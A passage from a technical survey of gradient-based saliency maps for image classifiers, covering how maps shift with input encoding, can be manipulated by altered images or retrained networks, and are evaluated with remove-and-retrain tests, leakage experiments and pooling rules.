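w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

so every later value in the network stays the same. Both networks classified 98.3% of the digits correctly and gave the same output for every image. Their plain gradients were also identical, because the same ReLUs were on, the weights had not changed, and biases do not appear in the backward pass. Guided back-propagation was unaffected for the same reason.

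Gradient times input does change. For example, suppose the score is 3x₁ + 2x₂ and the image has a white first pixel and a black second one. In the 0-to-1 code, the input is (1, 0) and the contributions are 3 and 0. In the other code, the input is (0, −1), the score is 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 5, and the contributions are 0 and −2. The score is still 3, because the new bias adds 5 to the −2, but the nonzero contribution now comes from the black pixel instead of the white one.

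The maps from integrated gradients with a baseline of zero and from a common form of LRP also change. With a black image as the baseline, the integrated gradients map stays the same, because the image and the baseline shift by the same amount. SmoothGrad behaves like whichever method it averages.

Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard to every image and adjusted the biases again. This time integrated gradients with a black baseline failed too, because the researchers still used a uniform image at the data's lowest pixel value as the baseline. In another experiment, they chose the added pattern so that a hand-drawn cat would appear in the attribution for a digit.

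These results are more damaging to gradient times input than to integrated gradients. A baseline of zero means a black image in one encoding and a white image in the other, so the two maps compare the input with different images. If the baseline is shifted in exactly the same way as the data, even by a checkerboard pattern, the attributions don't change. A researcher should therefore define the baseline as a picture and convert it along with the data.

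The plain gradient stays the same only under shifts, which add a constant to the pixel values. Multiplying the pixel values by 255 and dividing the first-layer weights by 255 leaves the predictions unchanged but makes every derivative 255 times smaller. Using the same factor for every channel preserves the map's pattern, but using different factors for red, green and blue can change which channel looks most important. Gradient times input is unaffected by this rescaling because the two factors cancel.

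Changing a network's weights does not change the input gradient if the function from input to output stays the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that rescaling weights in ways that cancel out can still reorder importance scores based on the gradients of those weights.

### Changing the image on purpose

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for barely visible image changes that alter the map but not the predicted label. They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The changes moved the highlighted area a long way, in one case from a truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to alter.

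Even when Ghorbani and colleagues raised or lowered each pixel value by 8 at random, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000. But the overall shape of the maps changed little, so this result is mainly a reason not to interpret individual pixels.

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made saliency maps match a picture of their choice. They gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, and made another map spell out that it had been manipulated. They tested six attribution methods on VGG-16, with 100 images for each method. The predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs moved by a median distance of about 0.001.

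All images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a small step along it changes the gradient's direction but not the score. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, where a ReLU switches on or off.

The small network from the earlier sections, S = 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4) − ReLU(x₂), has such a crease at (3, 1). The points (2.96, 0.97) and (3.02, 1.05) are 0.1 apart and both have a score of exactly 5. But the gradient is (3, −4) at the first point and (5, −2) at the second, so the input with the larger absolute gradient changes from x₂ to x₁.

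Dombrowski and colleagues turned this into a bound for networks with softplus in place of ReLU. If n(x) is the gradient rescaled to length 1, then for two nearby images p and q on the same surface

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max|·d(p, q) ≤ β·C·d(p, q)

where λ_max is the sharpest curvature in the area, d is the distance along the surface, β is the sharpness of the softplus, and C depends on the weights. The distance along a heavily folded surface can be much greater than the straight-line distance, so images that look the same can be far apart in this sense.

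Having many pixels makes the map easier to change. Changing each pixel value by ε can change a unit's input w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If w has length 1 and spreads evenly over 150,528 inputs, that sum is 388, so pixel changes too small to see can add up to a large change in w·x. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that the direction that changes the map fastest was usually close to perpendicular to the one that changes the prediction fastest, which helps explain why the predicted label can stay the same when the map changes.

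They say the attribution method still works, because the gradient correctly gives the network's sensitivity at both images. The network itself behaves differently at the two. This would not reassure a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy, since the two scans would look the same.

### Changing the network on purpose

A developer can also alter the network itself. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained three ImageNet classifiers so that their maps would be misleading while their predictions stayed accurate. Some of the altered networks produced maps that highlighted the border of every image. Others swapped the maps for elephants and fire trucks. Accuracy fell by around 2 percentage points for the network's top prediction and by 1 for its top five.

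The effect carried over to validation images not used in the retraining. This matters for pooled maps because averaging would preserve a false border highlight that appears in every image. But swapping the two classes worked well only on some networks, succeeding often on VGG19 and almost never on DenseNet121. Heo and colleagues mainly targeted Grad-CAM and late-layer LRP maps, so their success rates do not directly apply to pixel gradients.

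They checked whether the retraining had changed what the network relied on. Masking pixels in the order given by the original map reduced the altered network's score about as fast as the original network's. Masking them in the order given by the new, misleading map reduced the score less effectively than masking them in random order. The altered network therefore seemed to use much the same evidence as before, and only its map had changed. In a smaller example with income data, the altered classifier's explanations no longer showed its reliance on race and sex.

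*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a general reason why such manipulation is possible. Real images lie roughly on a surface of much lower dimension than the space of all possible pixel values. The network's outputs on that surface do not determine its derivatives in directions that leave it, so a developer can choose those derivatives freely. For instance, if a corner pixel is black (0) in every image, adding 100 times its value to the score for "dog" never changes a prediction, but it raises the gradient at that pixel by 100 in every dog's map. Taking the difference between two class scores would not remove this increase, because only one of the scores has changed.

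### Defences against manipulated maps

The bound suggests making the surface smoother. Dombrowski and colleagues keep the network's predictions but compute the map from a copy of the network in which softplus, with β around 1, replaces the ReLUs. This restored the original map for manipulated images. SmoothGrad gave similar protection, but it needs one pass for each noisy copy of the image, while the softplus version needs one in total. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map, but with much less success.

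Smoothing also made network manipulation harder. Heo and colleagues could give an altered VGG19 a convincingly false SmoothGrad map only by lowering its top-five accuracy by about 10 percentage points, a loss that would be easy to notice. As noted earlier, however, a smoothed map describes a smoothed function instead of the original.

Other defences change how the network is trained. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proves that the size of the weights limits the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that determines how fast the gradient changes. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, should therefore make maps harder to manipulate. The proof covers fully connected networks with smooth activations, so it does not apply directly to a convolutional ReLU network. Penalising the Hessian itself is more direct, but takes so much computation that *Provable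 Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) applies the exact penalty only to three tabular datasets. All these methods rely on the developer to apply them, so they protect against altered images but not against a developer who wants the map to mislead.

### Whether any ranking can be both faithful and stable

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim that some disagreement between retrained models is unavoidable when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. They consider a single importance value φ_j(f) ≥ 0 for each feature j in a model f, such as its average absolute Shapley value over a dataset. They then define three properties of a ranking:

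- It is faithful if it places j above k whenever φ_j(f) > φ_k(f).
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that, for any two features j and k in a correlated group, one model gives j more importance and another gives k more. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. A complete ranking must place one of the two features higher, say j. If the ranking is also stable, it places j higher for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the model that gives k more importance. So no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

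The proof is correct, but its conclusion adds little to its assumption. It never uses the correlation, and any two models that disagree about one pair of features would be enough. Caraker and colleagues address the harder question of when models must disagree. They argue that this happens if the two features are interchangeable in the data, the type of model has no built-in bias toward either, and the training procedure treats them alike. Each feature then ranks above the other in half of all training runs. Real features are rarely exactly interchangeable, and they admit that one step, which rules out exact ties within a model, lacks a rigorous proof. They also checked their results with the proof assistant Lean, which verifies the deductions but not whether the assumptions hold for a given dataset.

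Their remedy is to average importance over many models and report a tie where the features do not clearly differ. If the gap in importance between two features has a true mean of Δ across models and a standard deviation of σ, they recommend at least 2.71·σ²/Δ² models. That means 11 models if Δ is half of σ, and 271 if it is a tenth. For exactly interchangeable features, Δ is zero and the required number is infinite, so the method has to report a tie.

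The theorem applies only in a limited way to image gradients. It concerns one non-negative value per feature for the whole model, while a saliency map gives each pixel a separate, signed value for every image. A pooled map of magnitudes for aligned images would have the form the theorem needs, and neighbouring pixels are usually strongly correlated. But the symmetry argument fails for convolutional networks. In a fully connected network, swapping two pixels' weights gives another network of the same type with the pixels' roles exchanged. A convolutional network applies one kernel everywhere, so it has no separate weights for each pixel to swap. Caraker and colleagues call their result for neural networks conditional because it depends on training making one feature in each group dominant.

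For images, the measurements by Woerl and colleagues are therefore better evidence of instability than the theorem is. The conflict also matters less than the word "impossibility" suggests. An auditor needs a ranking that is faithful to one network, but does not need it to stay stable when the network is retrained. A scientist does need stability, but can usually accept ties between neighbouring pixels because they want to know which region matters.

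## Whether large gradients mark the evidence the model uses

People who read a saliency map usually assume that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) note in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* that SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided back-propagation all depend on some version of this assumption. Randomisation tests can't confirm it, because a map can change with the model's weights and still mark the wrong pixels. Researchers have instead tested it by masking the pixels that a map ranks high or low, and by building images in which they know where the evidence is.

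### Removing pixels and retraining

The simplest check is to blank out the top-ranked pixels and measure how far accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that accuracy can fall because the network was not trained on such images, as well as because information has been removed. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, a trained ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the masked photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there and the original network had failed mainly because of its training.

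Their remove-and-retrain test, ROAR, allows for this. They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trained five new networks on the result. The better the map, the more accuracy should drop, and any useful map should lower it more than a random ranking does. The table gives the accuracy (in %) after they removed 90% of the pixels from ImageNet and from two smaller collections, Birdsnap (birds) and Food-101 (dishes).

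| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food-101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.65 | 84.54 | 76.68 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 44.33 | 69.58 | 65.94 |
| Plain gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 | 68.20 |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 12.40 | 8.34 | 11.09 |

Plain gradients did worse than a random ranking and worse than an edge detector that does not use the network. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse still on the two smaller collections, leaving accuracies of 65.02% and 83.14%. Squaring the gradients before averaging them greatly improved the results, as did taking their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why, but noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects.

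The result for plain gradients is weaker evidence against the assumption than it looks, because the ranking ran from the most positive derivative to the most negative. The 10% of pixels that remained were therefore those with the most negative derivatives, which can be large in magnitude. When Hooker and colleagues squared the gradients first, to rank pixels by magnitude alone, the gradients did slightly better than random, which is still poor for a map that people use to find the evidence.

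The arrangement of the removed pixels also matters, because solid gaps can do more damage than scattered ones. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing one method's maps was enough to match Grad-CAM's score in a remove-and-retrain test on CIFAR-10. Some of the squared maps' advantage may therefore come from how the pixels they highlight are arranged.

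### Class information in the mask

A retrained network can also learn from the positions of the blanked-out pixels, as Srinivas and Fleuret remarked in 2019. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that detects whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so the test blanks out pixels on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The retrained network can infer the label from which side is blank, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score. The positions of randomly blanked pixels don't depend on the class, so comparing a map with a random ranking can make the map look worse than it is.

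Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the masked image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The test is meant to measure only I(C; x′ | M), the class information in the pixel values. I(C; M) is the class information in the mask itself. The last term can offset I(C; M), but the last term is zero if the network can tell from the image which pixels are missing, as it easily can when they all have the same colour.

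To measure the leak, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their remedy makes the gaps harder to see by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours (1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones) plus a little noise. Before this change, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight attribution methods, with a rank correlation of −0.01. Afterwards the correlation was 0.61. When the most important pixels were removed first, the smoothed version of integrated gradients went from last to first among four related methods.

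With the new filling, retraining hardly affected the rankings, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining step. Their test, ROAD, took 33 seconds for one method, while ROAR took 65 minutes on the same hardware. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses ROAD because of the leak. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* instead starts from an image with a planted trigger and restores the clean pixels where the map gives high scores.

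This criticism undermines the original ranking of methods, but it doesn't show how plain gradients would have scored without the leak, because the eight methods that Rong and colleagues compared were all versions of integrated gradients and guided back-propagation.

### Comparing the largest gradients with the smallest

Shah and colleagues tested the assumption more directly by comparing the pixels with the largest gradients against those with the smallest. They ranked pixels by magnitude, which avoids the problem with signs. For an attribution method A, they kept only the top k% of pixels in each image, set the rest to zero and trained a new network of the same architecture M. The accuracy it can reach is the predictive power of the top pixels. They did the same with the bottom k% and took the difference:

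DiffROAR_M(A, k) = PredPower_M(A_k^top) − PredPower_M(A_k^bot)

A positive value supports the assumption, and a random ranking gives zero on average. If the top 20% of pixels gave 60% accuracy and the bottom 20% gave 65%, the value would be −5 percentage points.

For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-10, which groups ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes, DiffROAR was negative whenever less than 40% of the pixels were kept, so the pixels with the smallest gradients predicted the class better than those with the largest. The same was true for gradients of the training loss when less than 30% were kept.

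Other networks gave milder results. With 20% of the pixels kept, DiffROAR was about −5 points for DenseNet121, 2 for InceptionV3 and 1 for VGG11. A fully connected network trained on photographs of house numbers had positive values throughout, but for one trained on Fashion MNIST, ranking pixels by gradient did no better than ranking them at random. The largest gradients therefore sometimes marked better evidence than the smallest, but in standard convolutional networks with 20% of the pixels kept, it was at most slightly better.

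DiffROAR has some of ROAR's weaknesses. The retrained network can still detect which pixels are missing, and the top and bottom masks may reveal different amounts about the class. Shah and colleagues got the same results when they filled the gaps with random noise instead of zeros, but noise is easy to recognise, so the masks could still be providing information about the class. They also acknowledge that the test assumes the retrained networks learn the same features as the original. Nobody can check this on real photographs without knowing which features those are.

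### Large gradients on an empty block

They therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the position of the evidence is known. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains the same square pattern of lines in both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

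A ResNet-18 and a fully connected network both reached 99.99% test accuracy. Setting the whole null block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks relied on the digit. Yet their gradients were large on both the digit and the null block.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient also marks places where other images in the dataset have their evidence, which they call feature leakage. As a control, they trained new networks on images in which the digit was always at the top. These networks had large gradients on the digit and small ones on the null block. The pattern of lines hadn't changed, so it can't by itself have caused the earlier large gradients on the null block. But now no training image had a digit at the bottom. The results were similar for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits together.

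The stray gradients are unlikely to be left over from the random weights at the start of training. On four real image datasets, the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than the gradients before training and uncorrelated with them.

A region can have large gradients and still contribute nothing as a whole. Suppose the network's weights on two pixels in the null block are 1 and −1, and both pixels have a value of 1. Each pixel has a gradient of magnitude 1, but their contributions cancel, so blanking both leaves the score unchanged. A different pattern there, such as a real digit, would change the score. The map therefore shows sensitivity correctly, as it did for the blank pixels in the handwritten twos. It is wrong only if it is taken to show where this image's evidence lies, which is how most people would read it.

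### A theorem about feature leakage

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of BlockMNIST. An input has d blocks and a label y of 1 or −1. One block j, chosen at random from the first d/2, contains the signal y·u\*, where u\* is a fixed pattern of length 1. Every block also contains a small amount of noise:

x = (ηg₁, …, y·u\* + ηg_j, …, ηg_d)

Here each g is a random vector of length at most 1, and the noise level η is below 1/(10d). The second half of the blocks never contains a signal.

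The theorem concerns a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer of ReLUs. It considers max-margin classifiers, which make the worst-classified example as clearly correct as possible. There exists such a classifier whose loss L has, at every input, a gradient satisfying

‖(∇ₓL)_i‖ = c > 0 for every block i ≤ d/2

‖(∇ₓL)_i‖ = 0 for every block i > d/2

The gradient therefore has equal magnitude on every block that can carry the signal and is zero on the rest. The map correctly excludes the blocks that are always noise, but it does not show which block contains the signal in this input.

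A small example shows why a network might behave like this. With ten blocks of one number each and no noise, an input might be (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The score S = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ classifies every such input correctly, and its gradient is 1 at all five positions where the nonzero number can appear. Gradient times input would attribute the whole score to the third position, but only because the other four inputs are exactly zero. In BlockMNIST, where the null block contains lines, integrated gradients, LRP, SmoothGrad and guided back-propagation all leaked too. So did occlusion, which covers small patches and records the change in the output.

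The theorem proves only that such a classifier exists. Other max-margin classifiers may have different gradients, and training a real network may not produce this one. The experiments partly address this uncertainty, since a trained network with 10,000 hidden units gave nearly equal weight to all five positions in the ten-number case.

### Suppressor variables

A feature can also have a large gradient because the model uses it to cancel noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues (2014), writing about linear models of brain recordings, illustrate this with two inputs:

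x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

Here z is the quantity of interest and d is an unrelated disturbance. The score S = x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly. Its gradient is (1, −1), so x₂ gets as much weight as x₁ even though x₂ is unrelated to z. An input like x₂ is called a suppressor variable. In a photograph, it might be a patch of background that shows how bright the light was. The network would subtract the brightness of that patch from the brightness of the object.

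The large gradient on x₂ correctly shows an auditor that the model depends on that input and that disturbing it would spoil the prediction. But a scientist studying the data would be wrong to conclude from the map that x₂ is related to z. In a brain recording, this mistake could mean assigning a mental process to a sensor that picks up only noise. Haufe and colleagues recommend checking how each input covaries with the model's output. If z and d are independent, the covariance of x₁ with S is the variance of z, while that of x₂ with S is zero.

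Suppressors also make remove-and-retrain tests harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four contained the signal, while a disturbance affected all 16. A linear model fitted to these data generally uses the other 12 inputs to cancel the disturbance. Removing those 12 first made the original model's accuracy fall quickly. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until the test reached the four informative inputs, because a model can cancel the disturbance using those four alone. Hooker and colleagues treat the retrained result as the correct one, and it does show which inputs contain the signal, but the original model did depend on the other 12.

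DiffROAR can even be negative when the gradient describes the model exactly. Suppose the disturbance is twice as strong in the first input, so that x₁ = z + 2d and x₂ = d, where z and d are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The task is to tell whether z is positive. The score S = x₁ − 2x₂ again recovers z, so the model is always right. Its gradient is (1, −2), which ranks x₂ first. However, a new model given only x₂ has 50% accuracy, while one given only x₁ has about 65%, so DiffROAR is about −15 points.

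The negative values for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 could partly reflect suppressors, though nobody has shown this. BlockMNIST is better evidence that large gradients can fall on pixels the prediction doesn't need, because its null block has no disturbance to cancel and blanking it changed almost nothing.

### What adversarial training changes

Networks trained to resist small malicious changes did much better in both of Shah and colleagues' tests. Adversarial training looks for the change δ that raises the loss most for each training image, then trains the network on the changed image:

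min_θ E[ max L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with every pixel's change at most ε

Here θ stands for the weights and E for the average over the training data. For small ε, the inner search adds roughly ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives of the loss. Training therefore favors removing any sensitivity that the network doesn't need.

The ten-number case shows how adversarial training can stop leakage. Shah and colleagues trained a network to resist changes of up to 0.35 in each input. If the score is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅, an attacker can lower all five inputs by 0.35, which takes the score from 1 to −0.75 and reverses the label. Suppose the network instead ignores inputs between −0.4 and 0.4 and counts only the excess outside that range. The attacker can lower the signal from 1 to 0.65, which still leaves an excess of 0.25, but cannot push the four empty positions far enough to count. The gradient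 of this score is 1 at the signal and 0 everywhere else. The adversarially trained network also had large gradients only at the signal, although it may have used a different rule.

On BlockMNIST, adversarially trained networks had large gradients on the digit and not on the null block. On all four real datasets, DiffROAR for adversarially trained networks was positive at every percentage of pixels kept below 100%, and it rose as ε increased. With 20% kept, it was about 15 points for the three architectures that had scored between −5 and 2 after ordinary training.

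The cost is lower accuracy on normal images, as Shah and colleagues also found. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, report these results:

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | ROAD score, ordinary | ROAD score, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
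| Imagenette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The 25.5-point drop in accuracy on Imagenette is probably not typical. The network still classified only 12.2% of attacked images correctly, which suggests that the training did not work well.

The ROAD scores for plain gradients, where a higher score means a more faithful map, barely changed. This is hard to reconcile with the large DiffROAR gains. The two tests differ in how they fill in removed pixels and whether they retrain the model, and the training settings also differed, so the conflict could have several causes. The evidence that adversarial training prevents leakage is strong on BlockMNIST, but the size of the benefit on photographs is still uncertain.

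Bhusal and colleagues also found that adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them less sensitive to noise added to the images. But the maps changed more for a given change in the class scores, which may be partly because adversarial training makes the scores change less. They reduced this problem by blurring the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training. The saliency maps from the blurred networks had ROAD scores of 0.23, 0.24 and 0.19 on the three datasets. In a study with 65 graduate students, these maps also got the highest ratings for sufficiency and trust, though such ratings measure how convincing the maps look rather than whether they are faithful.

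### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

Since gradients can mark the wrong place, a method whose attributions add up to the score may seem safer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for many questions it is not. Their main theorem covers any method with two properties:

- It is complete, with the model's average output as the reference if the baseline is a set of inputs.
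- It is linear if, whenever f is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the attribution of a feature depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem concerns someone who wants to use a feature's attribution to choose between two descriptions of how the model behaves near x, for example whether the output rises or falls when feature j increases. Sensitivity here means the probability of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity the probability of not reporting it when the first is present. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the description. For every rule based on the attributions,

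specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the model and guesses at random can achieve equality, so the attributions offer no guaranteed improvement over guessing.

The reason is that a complete method must account for the model's behaviour from the baseline to x, while the question concerns only its behaviour near x. Take one feature with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. One model is f(x) = x. Another is f(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5 and f(x) = 2 − x after that. Both models go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness forces an attribution of 1 in each case. But at x = 1 the first model is rising and the second is falling. The proof generalises this by keeping the model's behaviour near x fixed and changing it elsewhere to produce any desired attribution.

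The theorem requires a baseline that extends outside the area of interest and a sufficiently flexible class of models, which includes ReLU networks of reasonable size but not linear models. It concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prove that integrated gradients fails on a typical trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for a simple family of one-feature models, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a. With suitable baselines, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the derivative between 25% and 50% of the time.

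The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, because they are not complete and don't use a baseline. In the example above, the gradients are 1 and −1, which correctly distinguishes the two models. More generally, the derivative shows whether a model responds to small enough changes in a feature, but how small they must be depends on the model, as with the rippled line.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, then changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising a pixel would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. On these images, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME were all close to random guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets with few features. The image results cast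 doubt on claims about individual pixels, but the experiment did not test whether a map finds the right region.

Their advice is to define the question precisely and then query the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters, one can try n random values within a distance δ of the original and see whether the output ever changes by more than ε. If the output never changes faster than L times the change in the input, this test makes no false accusations and has a sensitivity of at least

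1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 queries are enough for a sensitivity of 90%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 queries to detect an output change of more than 1% when the pixels change by 5%.

A narrower question can take much less work to answer. An auditor who wants to know only whether removing a watermark changes the prediction can remove it from each test image and run the network again. Shah and colleagues did much the same when they blanked the null block, and so learned whether removing it changed the predictions, which they could not have learned from the large gradients there.

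## The arithmetic of averaging maps over a class

Computing saliency maps for n aligned images gives n derivatives at every pixel, and a pooled map reduces these to one number per pixel. Several formulas do this, and they can rank the same pixels in opposite orders because they measure different properties of the class.

### Pooling rules and their questions

Let g_ij be the derivative of the class score with respect to pixel i in image j, and let g_j be the vector of these derivatives for image j.

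| Rule | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | (1/n) Σ_j g_ij | How fast does the average score change if pixel i rises in every image? |
| Mean magnitude | (1/n) Σ_j abs(g_ij) | How strongly does the score usually respond, in either direction? |
| Root mean square | √((1/n) Σ_j g_ij²) | The same, with more weight on large responses |
| Share of positive signs | number of images with g_ij > 0, divided by n | How often would raising pixel i raise the score? |
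| Mean rank | (1/n) Σ_j r_ij, where r_ij is the pixel's rank by magnitude within image j | How high does the pixel usually stand among the pixels of its own image? |
| Average gradient outer product | (1/n) Σ_j g_j g_jᵀ | Which joint changes of many pixels affect the score most? |

Some of these rules are also used in sensitivity analysis, the study of how a simulation's output depends on its inputs. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) describes a screening method by Morris that averages an input's effect over many settings of all the inputs. A later revision averaged the magnitudes of the effects, because positive and negative effects can cancel. The software package *NeuralSens* (2020) computes the mean, standard deviation and mean square of the derivatives of neural networks.

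The next table applies five of the rules to four invented pixels. It gives the value each rule approaches as the number of images grows. A rank of 4 is the highest.

| Derivative at the pixel | Signed mean | Mean magnitude | Root mean square | Positive signs | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: 1 in every image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 2.2 |
| Flipping: 3 in half the images, −3 in the rest | 0 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 3.5 |
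| Noise: Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 4 | 0 | 3.2 | 4 | 50% | 3.2 |
| Rare: 10 in one image in 100, 0 in the rest | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1% | 1.0 |

The signed mean misses the pixel whose derivative changes sign between images, although in every image the score responds to it three times as strongly as to the pixel whose derivative keeps its sign. Photographs probably contain many sign-changing pixels because, as Smilkov and colleagues pointed out, a white ball and a dark ball give derivatives of opposite sign.

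Averaging magnitudes recovers the flipping pixel but ranks a pixel of pure noise above the steady pixel. More images don't help, because the mean magnitude of the noise converges to 3.19, and adding a steady derivative of 1 raises it only to 3.29. The signed mean of the noise does shrink with more images, with a typical error of 0.4 for 100 images and 0.04 for 10,000.

Reporting the standard deviation beside the mean distinguishes the steady pixel from the other three. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) describes a common scatterplot of the standard deviation against the mean magnitude. Neither number distinguishes the flipping pixel from noise, so the researcher has to find what the sign depends on. Separating white balls from dark ones would give the flipping pixel means of 3 and −3, while any split of the noise that ignores the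 derivatives themselves would leave both means near 0.

The rare pixel's mean magnitude is close to zero. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) warns that an input with high sensitivity in only a few samples gets a low pooled importance, which can mislead the user. The root mean square gives the rare pixel the same value as the steady one. An auditor looking for a watermark that appears on 1% of images would do better to record the largest derivative at each pixel, or the share of images in which the derivative there exceeds some threshold.

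### What the mean square can guarantee

The mean square has a useful theoretical property. Kucherenko and Iooss cite a proof that, for independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1,

S_i^tot ≤ ν_i / (π²V)

where ν_i is the mean squared derivative, V is the variance of the output and S_i^tot is the share of that variance that involves input i, alone or in combination with others. A small mean square therefore guarantees that the input matters little.

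An input with a large mean squared derivative may still contribute little to a function's variance. For the function x₁ + 0.01·sin(1000x₂), the mean squared derivative is 1 for x₁ and 50 for x₂, but x₁ accounts for more than 99.9% of the variance. Kucherenko and Iooss caution that for highly nonlinear models, ranking inputs by mean squared derivative can differ greatly from ranking them by contribution to variance. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so even the guarantee that a small mean squared derivative means a small contribution doesn't carry over directly to images.

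Noise keeps a mean square above zero even when the input has no effect, so it is hard to decide when the value is small enough to ignore. For regression networks, *Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (2019) derives the large-sample distribution of a weighted average of squared derivatives when the input has no effect. A researcher can then compare the observed value with that distribution instead of with zero.

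### Pairs of pixels

The average gradient outer product has one entry for every pair of pixels. Its diagonal holds the mean squares, and the other entries show whether two derivatives tend to have the same sign. Suppose two pixels on the ball have derivatives of (3, 3) in half the images and (−3, −3) in the rest. Their signed means are 0, but the matrix is

[9 9; 9 9]

If the two signs were unrelated, the off-diagonal entries would be 0. The matrix's top eigenvector, the direction of change to which the score responds most strongly on average, gives the two pixels equal weight. So the matrix records that the pixels act together, but not whether brightening them raises or lowers the score.

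For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the full matrix has about 22.7 billion entries, so researchers usually look at the diagonal or the first few eigenvectors. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) compared the matrix with one computed from a network's weights. The correlations were between 0.970 and 0.998 on four tasks with photographs of faces, including detecting smiles and neckties. This suggests that the pooled gradients capture much of what a network has learned, at least if it is fully connected. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) adds that a trained predictor's matrix resembles the true target function's matrix with surprisingly few samples, which would make it informative about the data as well.

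### Averages that describe no image

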